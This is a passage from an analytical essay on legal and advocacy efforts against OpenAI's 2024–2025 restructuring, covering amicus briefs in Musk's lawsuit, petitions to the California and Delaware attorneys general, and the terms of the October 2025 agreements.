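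She did offer an early trial of the trust claim, in the autumn of 2025, because of the public interest and the potential for harm if OpenAI converted unlawfully. The offer put some pressure on OpenAI, since investors who had put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if the company had not converted within two years. It is the closest thing to a result that Encode could claim, but it is poor evidence that Encode made a difference, because Musk's lawyers had also argued that the public would suffer.

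### The former employees' brief

Unlike Musk or Encode, the twelve former employees could offer first-hand knowledge of what OpenAI's leaders had told staff about the nonprofit. On 11 April 2025, Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, asked for permission to file their brief. Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* that they accused the company of betraying the mission that had first attracted them to it, and that one of them called Altman a "person of low integrity". They also argued that removing the nonprofit's control would breach the trust of employees and donors who had relied on OpenAI's commitments, according to MLex's *Former OpenAI employees say Microsoft, OpenAI should face Musk's US lawsuit* (2025).

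In her order on the defendants' motions to dismiss, Gonzalez Rogers refused permission to file the employees' brief, writing that it contained factual assertions and did not help her understand the legal issues she had to resolve. In the same passage she denied OpenAI's request to take notice of papers from Musk's earlier state lawsuit, saying she did not find those papers helpful. Some readers mistook that remark for a comment on the OpenAI charter, which the employees had discussed at length.

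Her reason makes sense given what she was deciding. On a motion to dismiss, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim. Musk had already alleged that OpenAI's leaders had made promises and broken them, so twelve more people saying the same could not change the answer. When Encode filed, by contrast, the judge had to weigh evidence and consider the public interest, so a brief about the public interest was relevant.

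The court might have accepted the employees' brief if it had been better timed, but probably would not have given it much weight. In her injunction ruling, Gonzalez Rogers gave little weight to news articles because they were hearsay, and she disregarded evidence that xAI submitted late. She would have had similar reasons to discount factual claims in a brief, because the people making them are not cross-examined. Former employees who want a court to act on what they saw are more useful as witnesses, but one of the parties usually has to call them.

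The judge's acceptance of Encode's brief is not a sign that she found its argument persuasive, because permission to file such briefs is easy to get. Encode itself told her that courts have generally "exercised great liberality" in admitting them, and it cited an earlier case in which she had done so.

The former employees' effort may not have been wasted. Less than two weeks later, the open letter *Not for Private Gain* made a similar argument to the attorneys general, and Fortune reported that Lessig had signed it. The attorneys general were a better audience for what the former employees knew because they can investigate factual claims.

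### What research says about amicus briefs

Most research on the influence of amicus briefs concerns the US Supreme Court, and its results are mixed. Joseph Kearney and Thomas Merrill's *The Influence of Amicus Curiae Briefs on the Supreme Court* (2000) examined more than 6,000 cases over 50 years. It found that a side with one or two briefs won somewhat more often when the other side had none, but that larger advantages did not seem to help. Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan's *Interest Group Success in the Courts* (1993) compared pairs of similar cases in which one litigant had amicus support and the other did not, and found that the litigants with support were no more likely to win.

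Even a clear correlation between amicus support and winning would be hard to interpret, because groups choose which cases to join. If they prefer cases that they expect to win, their side will tend to win even if the briefs have no effect. Matching similar cases reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because the strength of a legal argument is hard to measure.

For *Best Friends?* (2004), Kelly Lynch interviewed about 70 former Supreme Court clerks, the young lawyers who read filings for the justices. The clerks found amicus briefs most useful in technical areas of law, where an outsider might know something the parties had not explained.

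These results probably carry over only partly to a trial court. The Supreme Court mostly settles general questions of law that affect many people besides the parties, so it has reason to want outside views. A trial judge has to decide what happened between particular people, which outsiders seldom know. Richard Posner, then chief judge of a federal appeals court, wrote in *Ryan v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (1997) that most amicus briefs come from allies of a litigant, repeat that litigant's arguments and should not be allowed.

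The number of briefs is even less informative here, because the trial judge had only a few and they addressed different questions. The clerks' preference for new information is a more useful guide. Encode offered new information by explaining how a PBC's duties differ from a charity's, but the judge could decide the motion without it. The employees also offered new information, but at a time when she had no use for it.

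### The objection that Encode sided with a competitor

Encode was supporting a motion by Musk, who founded xAI, a competitor of OpenAI. OpenAI told the court that Musk was trying to hamstring a competitor, and anyone who helped him could be suspected of joining that effort. Such suspicion can seriously harm a group that depends on its reputation for caring about the public. OpenAI later used subpoenas in the same case to demand information from some of its nonprofit critics.

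Encode anticipated part of this criticism. It declared that no party's lawyer had written any of the brief and that only Encode and its counsel had paid for it. It also limited its support to the challenge to the restructuring. These are good answers to the charge that Encode was working for Musk. A victory for Encode would still have helped xAI, which is awkward, but an amicus cannot choose the plaintiff, and nobody else had brought a case in which a judge might stop the restructuring.

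There is little sign that the association with Musk damaged the groups' standing with officials. California's objection to his personal stake did not apply to Encode, and the open letter to the attorneys general in April 2025 still attracted prominent signatories. Musk's reputation may have deterred other supporters, but there would be no record of them.

Musk weakened the legal argument for an injunction when he bid $97 billion for OpenAI on 10 February 2025, six days after the injunction hearing. OpenAI argued that the bid was inconsistent with his claim that the assets had to stay in the charity. Gonzalez Rogers said she did not need to consider the offer because Musk had failed to meet his burden without it, but she noted that it "does undermine the claim of irreparable harm". The bid also conflicted with the position of Encode, which had supported Musk's motion and argued that control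 of OpenAI should not be for sale at any price.

### The verdict of May 2026

The early trial did not take place in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI completed its restructuring that October, so by the time the case came to trial in the spring of 2026, the court could no longer prevent it. Musk asked the court to undo the restructuring by restoring OpenAI as a nonprofit research organisation, and to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Seeks Ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman as Trial Looms* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the trial would have two parts, with the judge deciding on remedies in the second.

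On 18 May an advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict did not bind Judge Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted the finding and dismissed the claims against OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. The claims were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that should in fairness be returned).

Because the verdict was based on the deadline for suing, it left open whether Musk's gifts had created a trust and whether OpenAI had broken it. Encode also got no ruling on its argument. Safety groups might have learned even from a loss on the merits how a court views the difference between a charity's duties and a PBC's. Instead, they have one judge's conditional remarks about the public interest, made before the restructuring took its final form.

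An appeal would not easily fill that gap. The Ninth Circuit would first have to decide whether Musk had missed the deadline, which depends largely on what he knew and when. Safety groups could file briefs, but they have no special knowledge of that question. Even if Musk won on that question, the appeals court could send the case back to Gonzalez Rogers without deciding whether there was a trust. An appeal in xAI's separate trade-secret case against OpenAI would not help either, because that case does not raise the charity question.

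## Letters and petitions to the attorneys general against OpenAI's restructuring

While Musk's lawsuit moved through federal court, other opponents of the restructuring wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who can enforce a charity's purpose without proving what its founders promised a donor. The letters came from a consumer group, a rival company, a coalition of Californian charities and unions, and a group of law professors, AI researchers and former OpenAI staff. Their demands differed. In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, and the dispute shifted to how much control the nonprofit would keep in practice.

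### The proposal of December 2024

Reuters reported in September 2024 that OpenAI planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control. OpenAI (2024) published the plan at the end of December. The for-profit company would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) with ordinary shares and would run the business. The nonprofit would exchange its interest for shares in the PBC, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would also hire staff to do charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

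OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. In 2019 it had expected to need about $10 billion to build AGI. By 2024 large companies were investing hundreds of billions in AI, and OpenAI said that investors able to supply such sums wanted conventional shares. It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of its investors, but critics thought the structure was meant to prevent that.

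The plan would have made the nonprofit very rich and taken away its authority over AI. By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had agreed to a $40 billion funding round led by SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. NBC DFW reported that OpenAI could lose as much as $10 billion of that if it did not restructure by 31 December.

### Public Citizen and Meta

Robert Weissman, the president of Public Citizen, first wrote to Bonta on 9 January 2024, almost a year before OpenAI published its plan. Public Citizen (2024) argued that the failed dismissal of Altman showed the for-profit company was controlling the nonprofit, when the law required the opposite. Microsoft had also gained an observer's seat on the board. Weissman asked Bonta to investigate and, if the facts supported it, to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, which California law allows when a charity fails to carry out its purposes. The value of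 its assets would then endow one or more foundations for AI ethics and safety. As a precedent, he cited Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that had moved its assets into a for-profit subsidiary. The state made it give more than $3.2 billion to charitable health foundations.

Weissman repeated the request in March, in *Follow Up Letter to California Attorney General on OpenAI’s Nonprofit Status*, and wrote again in June. Public Citizen's *Fourth Letter to California Attorney General Rob Bonta*, sent on 30 September, days after the Reuters report, estimated what the nonprofit's control was worth. Buyers usually pay a control premium on top of the ordinary share price to run a company, which Weissman put at 20 to 30 percent of the company's value. OpenAI was reportedly worth $150 billion, so control alone should cost at least $30 billion. He wanted more than that because the new controllers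 would be free to maximise profit, and because investors were asking OpenAI to remove its profit caps, in which case the nonprofit would lose its right to all profits above them. The estimate is rough, since premiums from ordinary takeovers are a poor guide to the value of controlling a company that may build AGI.

Weissman also asked that OpenAI pay for an independent expert board that would report to Bonta and decide when the company had built AGI. He argued that there would then be a strong case for transferring the technology to the State of California, and that OpenAI should at least have to license it free of charge to the state and federal governments. He conceded that this was unorthodox.

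Jennings opened Delaware's review on 9 October 2024, nine days after that letter. Her office attributed the review to press reports from late September, and these probably prompted it rather than the letter, since Public Citizen had addressed all four of its letters to Bonta. Weissman first wrote to both attorneys general on 17 December, in Public Citizen's *OpenAI’s For-Profit Transformation Payments Must Go to New, Independent Charitable Enterprise*. He argued that the nonprofit could not bargain for a fair price because Altman sat on its board and would also run the company on the other side of the deal, so he wanted a new charity to receive the payment. In January he told Marketplace (2025) that OpenAI was proposing to pay the nonprofit sector "basically by paying themselves".

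Meta, a competitor of OpenAI, had written to Bonta on 12 December 2024. According to The Markup (2025), which cited *The Wall Street Journal*, Meta warned of "seismic implications for Silicon Valley" if startups could have a charity's tax status until they began to make money. Reuters also saw the letter, The News International reported. Meta's concern was reasonable, and the Californian petitioners raised a similar one four months later. But Meta stood to gain if OpenAI struggled to raise money, and Meta's involvement made it easier for OpenAI to portray its critics as allies of its competitors.

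### The petition of 9 April 2025

More than 50 Californian organisations petitioned Bonta on 9 April 2025. LatinoProsperity, which works to build wealth in Latino communities, and the San Francisco Foundation led the group. They had first raised the matter with him in January, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition*. By April, Bonta's office had asked OpenAI for details of the restructuring and said its investigation was ongoing. Orson Aguilar, the head of LatinoProsperity, complained that there had been no "meaningful action".

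The petitioners accused OpenAI of having already failed to protect its charitable assets and of "allowing these charitable assets to be diverted for private profit" (quoted in KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises*). They wanted Bonta to stop the restructuring until he had calculated the full market value of the nonprofit's assets and directed OpenAI to transfer that value to independent nonprofits.

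The coalition valued the charitable assets at up to $300 billion in the San Francisco Foundation's press release *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*. That figure is an upper limit, because it was the valuation of the whole company in the SoftBank round, and investors and employees had claims on part of it. Applying Public Citizen's percentages to the same valuation gives $60 billion to $90 billion for control, before any payment for the profit caps.

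One petitioner, the California Wellness Foundation, exists because the state made HealthNet, a health insurer, give up its charitable assets when it became a for-profit company. The foundation's chief executive, Richard Tate, said that Bonta now had a similar opportunity.

OpenAI replied that it was not selling the nonprofit but "doubling down on its work", and pointed to a new commission that would advise the nonprofit on its philanthropy. It named the commission's advisers six days after the petition. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) shows that one of them was Robert Ross, a former head of The California Endowment, which had signed the petition. The commission also asked every petitioner for suggestions. OpenAI was offering these groups a say in how the nonprofit would spend its money, though they had asked for the money to be taken out of its control.

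### The Not For Private Gain letter

The Not For Private Gain coalition wrote to both attorneys general on 17 April 2025, delivered the letter to OpenAI's board on 22 April and published it the next day. *Not for Private Gain* began with OpenAI's articles of incorporation, which commit it to ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, but not to building AGI. Under its charter, OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped someone else achieve that outcome. Greg Brockman made the same distinction in 2019, when he said that the true mission was for AGI to go well for humanity. OpenAI therefore could not justify the restructuring simply by showing that it would help the company compete.

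The signatories then listed six safeguards that the restructuring put at risk:

- the charitable purpose came before profit;
- OpenAI's leaders had a legal duty to that purpose, which the attorneys general could enforce;
- investors' profits had a cap, and the nonprofit owned anything above it;
- a majority of the board had to be independent;
- AGI, once built, would belong to the nonprofit;
- OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project that was close to AGI, and help it.

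Altman told Congress in May 2023 that the structure kept OpenAI focused on its mission, and he described the first five of these safeguards. The signatories asked what had changed by September 2024.

The signatories gave most weight to the first two. An attorney general can sue the directors of a charity who neglect its purpose, but only shareholders, who have a financial reason to favour profit, can sue the directors of a PBC over how they balance profit against the public benefit. The signatories shrewdly pointed out that the attorneys general would therefore be giving up their own power over how OpenAI developed AGI. The case on the other four was less certain because OpenAI had not published enough detail, and the signatories could only mark the independent board and the promise to help a rival as "unknown".

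The signatories also argued that no payment could make up for the loss of control. Californian courts have held that a charity must use donations for the purpose they were given for, even if another use would also do good. Work in health care and education, however admirable, was not OpenAI's purpose. The letter compared the plan to a charity for the safe development of nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other good causes. As precedent, the signatories cited a 2002 case in which Pennsylvania's attorney general sued to stop a charitable trust from selling its controlling interest in the Hershey chocolate company. The court thought that even a control premium would be inadequate. The ruling does not bind courts in California or Delaware, but it showed that an attorney general could challenge such a sale without disputing the price.

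The nonprofit might not be paid for giving up control of the company. OpenAI had said that the nonprofit would exchange its current economic interest for shares, but had put no value on its control. The nonprofit could therefore become enormously wealthy solely from an interest it already owned.

OpenAI answered that it needed investment to stay at the frontier. The signatories replied that this helped the mission only if humanity would be better off with OpenAI building AGI first, and that OpenAI now wanted to shed the duty that most distinguished it from its competitors. If the worry was that China would win, they added, OpenAI could lend its computing power and staff to another American developer. They also pointed out that investors had complained about an unfamiliar capital structure, but OpenAI had never explained why it could not simplify that structure and leave the nonprofit in control.

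At the end of the letter, the signatories asked the attorneys general to put 13 questions to OpenAI, including who would own AGI and what part investors had played in the board's decision. They also asked them to stop the restructuring and preserve all six safeguards. They wanted the nonprofit's board to have its own staff and budget, and the attorneys general to remove any director who had undermined the integrity of the decision to restructure.

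Ten former OpenAI employees signed the letter, though press reports differ on the number. Goldman (2025), in *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG*, counted and named nine, leaving out Page Hedley, the letter's organiser and also a former employee. An Associated Press report carried by MarketBeat referred to Hedley "and nine other ex-OpenAI workers". Some coverage also mentions twelve, which is the size of the group that tried to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit. Five people were in both groups. The coalition stressed that it had no connection with the lawsuit, and Geoffrey Hinton said he was happy to see an effort to hold OpenAI to its mission "that does not involve Elon Musk".

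### Control or compensation

The petitioners and the Not For Private Gain coalition both asked Bonta to halt the restructuring, but the petitioners would have let it go ahead once OpenAI had paid. If the nonprofit kept control, as the coalition wanted, there would be no sale and perhaps no payment, so Bonta could not fully satisfy both groups.

The underlying disagreement was about whether the existing nonprofit was worth saving. Public Citizen thought that it had failed, and that leaving it in charge would only protect the people who had taken it over. The safety advocates agreed that it had let OpenAI break promises, but they saw its legal duty as the only way to make the company put safety first. The new foundations Public Citizen wanted, however rich, would have no vote on whether OpenAI released a dangerous model. That is a strong argument for keeping the nonprofit in control if its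 directors will use that control or an attorney general will make them. If neither will, Public Citizen's remedy at least produces something of value.

The division was not always clear. Public Citizen wanted the money to go to AI safety and also sought public control over AGI. The petitioners also objected that a corporate board unaccountable to the public would make every important decision at OpenAI. But most of their signatories worked on poverty, labour and civil rights, and an independent fund could do more for that work than a veto over AI models.

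### The change of plan on 5 May 2025

On 5 May OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2025) described the company as "reversing course", but much of the December plan survived. Axios' *OpenAI scuttles for-profit transformation* (2025) explained that OpenAI had planned both to turn its subsidiary into a PBC and to make that company independent of the nonprofit. OpenAI still planned to create the PBC, but the nonprofit would now control it and own a large block of its shares.

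OpenAI would remove the profit caps. Altman told employees that the caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. The Not For Private Gain coalition had accused OpenAI of confusing simplifying its capital structure with removing the nonprofit's control. OpenAI in effect separated the two by simplifying the structure and leaving the nonprofit in charge, but the coalition had also wanted to keep the caps.

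Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, said the board had decided "after hearing from civic leaders" and after talks with both attorneys general's offices. He did not name the leaders. He may have meant the petitioners, whom OpenAI's lawyers described with a similar phrase ten days later, but the company was also consulting, through its commission, civic leaders it had chosen.

The announcement came 18 days after the Not For Private Gain letter and 26 days after the petition. By then Delaware's review had been open for almost seven months, and Bonta's office was already investigating before either letter arrived.

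### What "control" meant

A week after the announcement, on 12 May, five members of the Not For Private Gain coalition sent the attorneys general an update to *Not for Private Gain*. They called the new plan a possible step in the right direction, but found that it did not clearly secure any of the six safeguards:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|---|
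| Charitable purpose comes before profit | Yes | No | No by default |
| Duty to the purpose that attorneys general can enforce | Yes | No | No by default |
| Capped profits, with the excess going to the nonprofit | Yes | Rumoured no | No |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default | No by default |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Unknown | Unknown |

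"By default" means under Delaware's ordinary rules for a PBC. OpenAI could depart from those rules by writing different terms into the new company's certificate of incorporation, but it had not said whether it would.

The coalition mainly argued that controlling a company's votes is different from running the company. Under the existing structure, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company through a wholly owned entity, and the company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit. After the restructuring, the nonprofit would be a controlling shareholder and would mainly elect directors and vote on major transactions. The public benefit corporation's directors would make the daily decisions, and they would have to balance the mission against shareholders' interests even if the nonprofit had chosen them. The nonprofit could perhaps dismiss directors who favoured profit, but their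 replacements would have the same legal duty and might feel bound to make the same choice. The attorneys general would also lose power, because they supervise the nonprofit and can reach the business only through the nonprofit's authority.

The coalition no longer asked the attorneys general to stop the conversion to a PBC. It asked instead for a clause in the certificate of incorporation that made the mission the directors' primary duty. To enforce that clause, it wanted either stronger powers for the nonprofit, including the power to dismiss directors and executives, or independent oversight at least as strong as that of the attorneys general. The coalition left the profit caps and the ownership of AGI out of this letter because it considered them important, but less so than an enforceable duty to the mission.

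### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI's lawyers answered the April petition on 15 May in a 13-page letter to Bonta. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025) first made the letter public. The lawyers wrote that the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time and for any reason. The PBC would also need the nonprofit's consent to change its mission or sell the company.

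This met one of the requests the coalition had made three days earlier. Tyler Whitmer told Lovely he was glad to learn of it, but called it "a far cry from" the direct control the nonprofit still had. The power to remove directors probably matters more than the coalition acknowledged. Since PBC directors have wide discretion, a determined nonprofit could keep choosing people who would put safety first. But the directors would have no duty to put safety first, and the attorneys general could enforce only the nonprofit board's own duty to the mission.

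OpenAI offered little reassurance about the directors' duty. Its lawyers wrote that the PBC would operate under the nonprofit's control "just as the Capped-Profit Enterprise does today". But in the same letter they wrote that investors in the existing company had to accept that its mission came before profit, and acknowledged that the PBC's directors would have to balance the mission against other interests. The coalition was right that this was a change in the law governing the company, and the lawyers did not explain why the mission had to lose its priority.

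They did explain why OpenAI wanted a conventional structure. Many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds, and those who invested had made their money conditional on changes. Lovely thought this contradicted a Bloomberg report that investors had offered more than OpenAI needed in October 2024, but both can be true if some investors stayed away while others competed to invest. After the May announcement, SoftBank's finance chief said that "nothing has really changed" from SoftBank's perspective. Either investors had never needed the nonprofit to give up control, which undermines the case OpenAI made in December, or they did not expect the control it kept to get in their way.

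The lawyers also told Bonta that it was "just not true" that OpenAI planned to eliminate the nonprofit's control over its core work. OpenAI no longer planned to do so when the lawyers wrote, but the petitioners had been describing its April plan. The lawyers repeatedly brought up Musk and said the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors. Aguilar objected to the implication that his coalition was working with Musk. The Not For Private Gain coalition said it had taken no money from OpenAI's competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one.

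The petitioners and OpenAI also disagreed about why almost all of the company's staff had backed Altman in November 2023. The petitioners had pointed to the employees' financial interests, and OpenAI's lawyers replied that there was "zero support" for that claim. But the company had been arranging a sale of employees' shares at the time, at a valuation of $86 billion, and a former employee who had signed the letter supporting Altman told Lovely that people had millions of dollars at stake. This anonymous account gives the petitioners' claim some support, though it cannot establish what hundreds of people were thinking.

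OpenAI's best arguments concerned the money. Its lawyers wrote that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its interests in the for-profit company, and that it had never diverted them to private use. They said that when the nonprofit transferred assets to the new company in 2019, it received a stake that an independent valuation found to be fair. They also argued that the health care precedents did not apply, because the nonprofit was not converting or giving up control and the California statute behind those precedents covers only health facilities. In their view, the petitioners wanted Bonta to value and redistribute assets based on a change of control that would never happen.

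By keeping the nonprofit in control, OpenAI had given the safety advocates part of what they wanted and weakened the civic groups' case for a payout. But the nonprofit was about to exchange its right to all profits above the caps, potentially a huge sum if OpenAI succeeded, for ordinary shares. That exchange still required a valuation to judge whether the nonprofit would get enough in return, whoever controlled the company.

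Weissman pressed that question in Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* in September 2025, the day after OpenAI said that the nonprofit's stake would be worth $100 billion. He argued that the nonprofit should receive at least the amount by which removing the caps had raised the company's value, which might well be more than $100 billion. He also rejected the May plan as a whole, because OpenAI would answer to almost nobody except its nonprofit, which in his view already did whatever the company wanted.

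## The October 2025 agreements with OpenAI and the advocates' part in them

On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed its restructuring, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose it in return for a list of commitments. Under these agreements the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept its authority over safety but lost most of its authority over the rest of the business. The most important term resembles something the Not For Private Gain coalition had asked for in May, and the coalition may deserve some credit for it. Most of the other terms can be explained at least as well by factors other than the coalition's influence.

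### What OpenAI promised

California's agreement is a signed contract, the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware's is a Statement of No Objection, which Jennings issued the next day. The terms are nearly the same, but only California obtained a promise that the nonprofit and the company would keep their headquarters in the state. The Not For Private Gain coalition's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) counts 20 concessions across the two documents.

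The central term requires the new PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This rule, which OpenAI had to write into the PBC's certificate of incorporation, overrides the balancing that Delaware law otherwise requires of a PBC's directors. If tests raise doubts about a model's safeguards, for example, the directors may not weigh those doubts against the revenue the model would bring in. They could still argue that releasing the model serves the mission, because OpenAI's charter states that the organisation must be at the frontier to influence how AGI turns out. A director with commercial motives could therefore probably give a permissible reason for the release.

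Outside safety and security, the ordinary balancing applies. Not For Private Gain regretted that it covers lobbying, where OpenAI's commercial interests may also conflict with its mission.

The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards or halt a model's release, even when the model meets OpenAI's risk thresholds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. He cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

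The nonprofit also holds Class N shares, which give it the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors. The PBC needs the nonprofit's written approval to change the mission, sell the company or create other shares that vote on directors. The nonprofit can remove directors, but under the PBC's certificate, shareholders can also remove them with two-thirds of the votes. Shareholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months.

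That would be hard to do against the nonprofit's wishes. Fortune (2026) put the nonprofit's stake at 26 percent and Microsoft's at 27 percent. If every share carries one vote, the other shareholders hold 74 percent and would need about nine-tenths of their votes to reach two-thirds of the total, which is impossible without Microsoft. Issuing new shares would make it easier if that reduced the nonprofit's percentage.

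The agreements also give both attorneys general more information about OpenAI. Members of the nonprofit's board must be available to meet them twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a reduction in its own rights. The attorneys general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense. They cannot veto it, but the notice period gives them enough time to ask a court for an injunction.

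### Enforcement and unpublished terms

OpenAI cannot end the California agreement without the state's written consent. Disputes go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement sets no fines or other penalties, so a judge would have to decide the remedy for a breach. According to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, both attorneys general said they would not object as long as OpenAI met the conditions, and they reserved the right to go to court. Jennings told the *Financial Times* that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom".

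Advocates cannot enforce the agreements, because California's applies only to its two parties. A group that believes OpenAI has broken a term can write to the attorney general again or ask for permission to sue as a relator. A future attorney general could also agree with OpenAI to end the contract without advocates' consent.

Bonta agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring on the condition that the company had not left out any fact material to his review. If OpenAI withheld such a fact, he could argue that he is free to object, although a court might be reluctant to undo the restructuring after investors have relied on it.

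The scope of "safety and security" is unclear. It includes everything the Safety and Security Committee decides, but the committee's authority covers safety and security, so the definition is partly circular. OpenAI has not published the resolution containing the details, which the nonprofit's board adopted on 15 September 2024. It also has not published the contract that gives the committee the right to approve the PBC's actions, or the one that requires the PBC to supply the nonprofit with staff and technology. The attorneys general can demand these documents, but the public cannot tell whether, for example, the committee must approve the company's internal use of a powerful model before release.

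### The outcome compared with the earlier structures

Not For Private Gain compared eight features of the outcome with OpenAI's previous structure and its proposal of December 2024:

| Feature | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 proposal | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Yes, over management | No | Approves safety and security decisions; appoints PBC directors and can remove them |
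| Oversight by attorneys general | Yes, through the nonprofit's control | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the 20 concessions |
| Majority-independent board | Yes | Not required | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | No by default | Yes, with the rest of the charter |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2% of equity and all profits above the caps | About 9–19% of equity | 26% of equity and a warrant |
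| Philanthropy | Little | Health care, education and science | Health and disease, and technical work on resilience to AI |

The outcome is better than the 2024 proposal on almost every line, but worse than the previous structure on most of them. Some entries also make the outcome look better than it is. The PBC's own board decides which of its directors count as independent. The charter, which the PBC must publish as the principles it will use to carry out its mission, includes the promise to stop competing with a safer project and assist it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the charter one of the key concessions the state won. But OpenAI did not put the promise in the PBC's certificate, and Not For Private Gain acknowledged that the promise does not legally bind the company without this step.

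The nonprofit's loss of AGI may matter most. Under the old arrangement, AGI would have belonged to the nonprofit, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to it. The nonprofit could therefore have decided not to sell AGI if it thought that was best for humanity. Microsoft's rights no longer exclude AGI, and the nonprofit can influence its use only by appointing directors and through the safety committee. Not For Private Gain accepted that the old rule would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public, but called its end "a poignant loss".

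The nonprofit's control also depends on who sits on its board. When the restructuring took effect, Kolter was the only nonprofit director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. Removing PBC directors for neglecting the mission would therefore mostly require the nonprofit's directors to dismiss themselves. The other members of the safety committee also sit on both boards, so they help run the business whose models they may have to stop. The states required these directors to receive annual training on their separate duties, but one of the trainers is the PBC's chief compliance officer.

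Directors who sit on both boards attend the PBC's meetings and know what the company is doing, which a separate board could struggle to find out. But a nonprofit board with its own staff and a majority of separate directors would have had both independence and information. The agreements require only one more separate director within a year.

### What the nonprofit received

In January 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the nonprofit might get a stake worth about $30 billion. That would have been 19 percent of OpenAI at the $157 billion valuation investors gave it in October 2024, or 9 percent at the $340 billion valuation at which it was reportedly raising money by January. The nonprofit eventually received 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, which implies a valuation of about $500 billion for OpenAI.

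Part of that $100 billion increase came from OpenAI's growth in value. At a $500 billion valuation, a 19 percent stake would have been worth $95 billion and a 9 percent stake $45 billion, so the larger percentage added between $35 billion and $85 billion. Some of this may have been added late in the negotiations, since OpenAI was still proposing a $100 billion stake in September 2025, when Public Citizen asked the attorneys general to reject the proposal. Jennings counted fair financial treatment of the nonprofit among her priorities, so the states may have bargained for more. The California agreement does not mention the size of the stake.

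It is much harder to say whether the nonprofit gained or lost compared with the old structure. It reportedly owned only about 2 percent of the equity then, but it would also have received every dollar above the investors' profit caps. Suppose, as a simplified example, that the caps totaled $100 and the nonprofit was entitled to 2 percent of payouts up to that point and everything beyond it. If OpenAI paid out $100 in total, the nonprofit would get $2 under the old structure and $26 under the new one. At about $132, it would get roughly $34 under either structure. At $1,000, it would get $902 under the old structure and $260 under the new one.

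The nonprofit is therefore better off if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success and possibly much worse off if it becomes as profitable as its founders thought AGI might make it. OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its caps, so outsiders cannot calculate the break-even point.

A warrant makes up for some of this loss by giving the nonprofit additional shares if the PBC's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, which would take growth of about 17 percent a year. OpenAI has described the additional equity as significant but has not disclosed the number of shares. Not For Private Gain worried that the warrant would reward the nonprofit for favouring speed over caution. The rule on safety decisions formally addresses this by barring directors from considering stockholders' financial interests, including the nonprofit's, but an incentive of that size may still influence them.

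EyesOnOpenAI, the Californian coalition of civic groups, valued the nonprofit's assets at a minimum of $180 billion in a press release of 6 May 2026, Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The release does not explain the figure. If the coalition meant what the nonprofit should have received in October 2025, the nonprofit's stake was about $50 billion too small, and a fair share would have been 36 percent. But the figure could also describe what the nonprofit already owned, because OpenAI's value had risen since October. By September 2026 the existing stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain (2026).

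### Whether the advocates influenced the terms

EyesOnOpenAI describes itself as one of the driving forces behind Bonta's investigation, which it says led OpenAI to drop its original plan. The dates count against the first claim. In October 2025 Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start in the spring of 2024. The coalition's leaders first approached him in January 2025. Public Citizen has a better claim, since it wrote to him in January and March 2024, but Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that February could also have prompted the investigation. Bonta's figure may be imprecise, because he said the investigation covered OpenAI's initial plan to restructure, which did not become public until September 2024.

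Delaware's review began in October 2024, six months before the letters of April 2025. The Delaware Department of Justice credits Jennings and Bonta with prompting OpenAI's change of plan in May 2025 and does not mention any outside group. Both officials and advocates tend to claim credit for such changes.

The terms themselves are better evidence. Not For Private Gain had made specific requests in April and May, and most of them have some counterpart in the agreements:

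| Request | Term obtained |
|---|---|
| A duty in the PBC's certificate to put the mission above all other interests | Yes, but only for safety and security |
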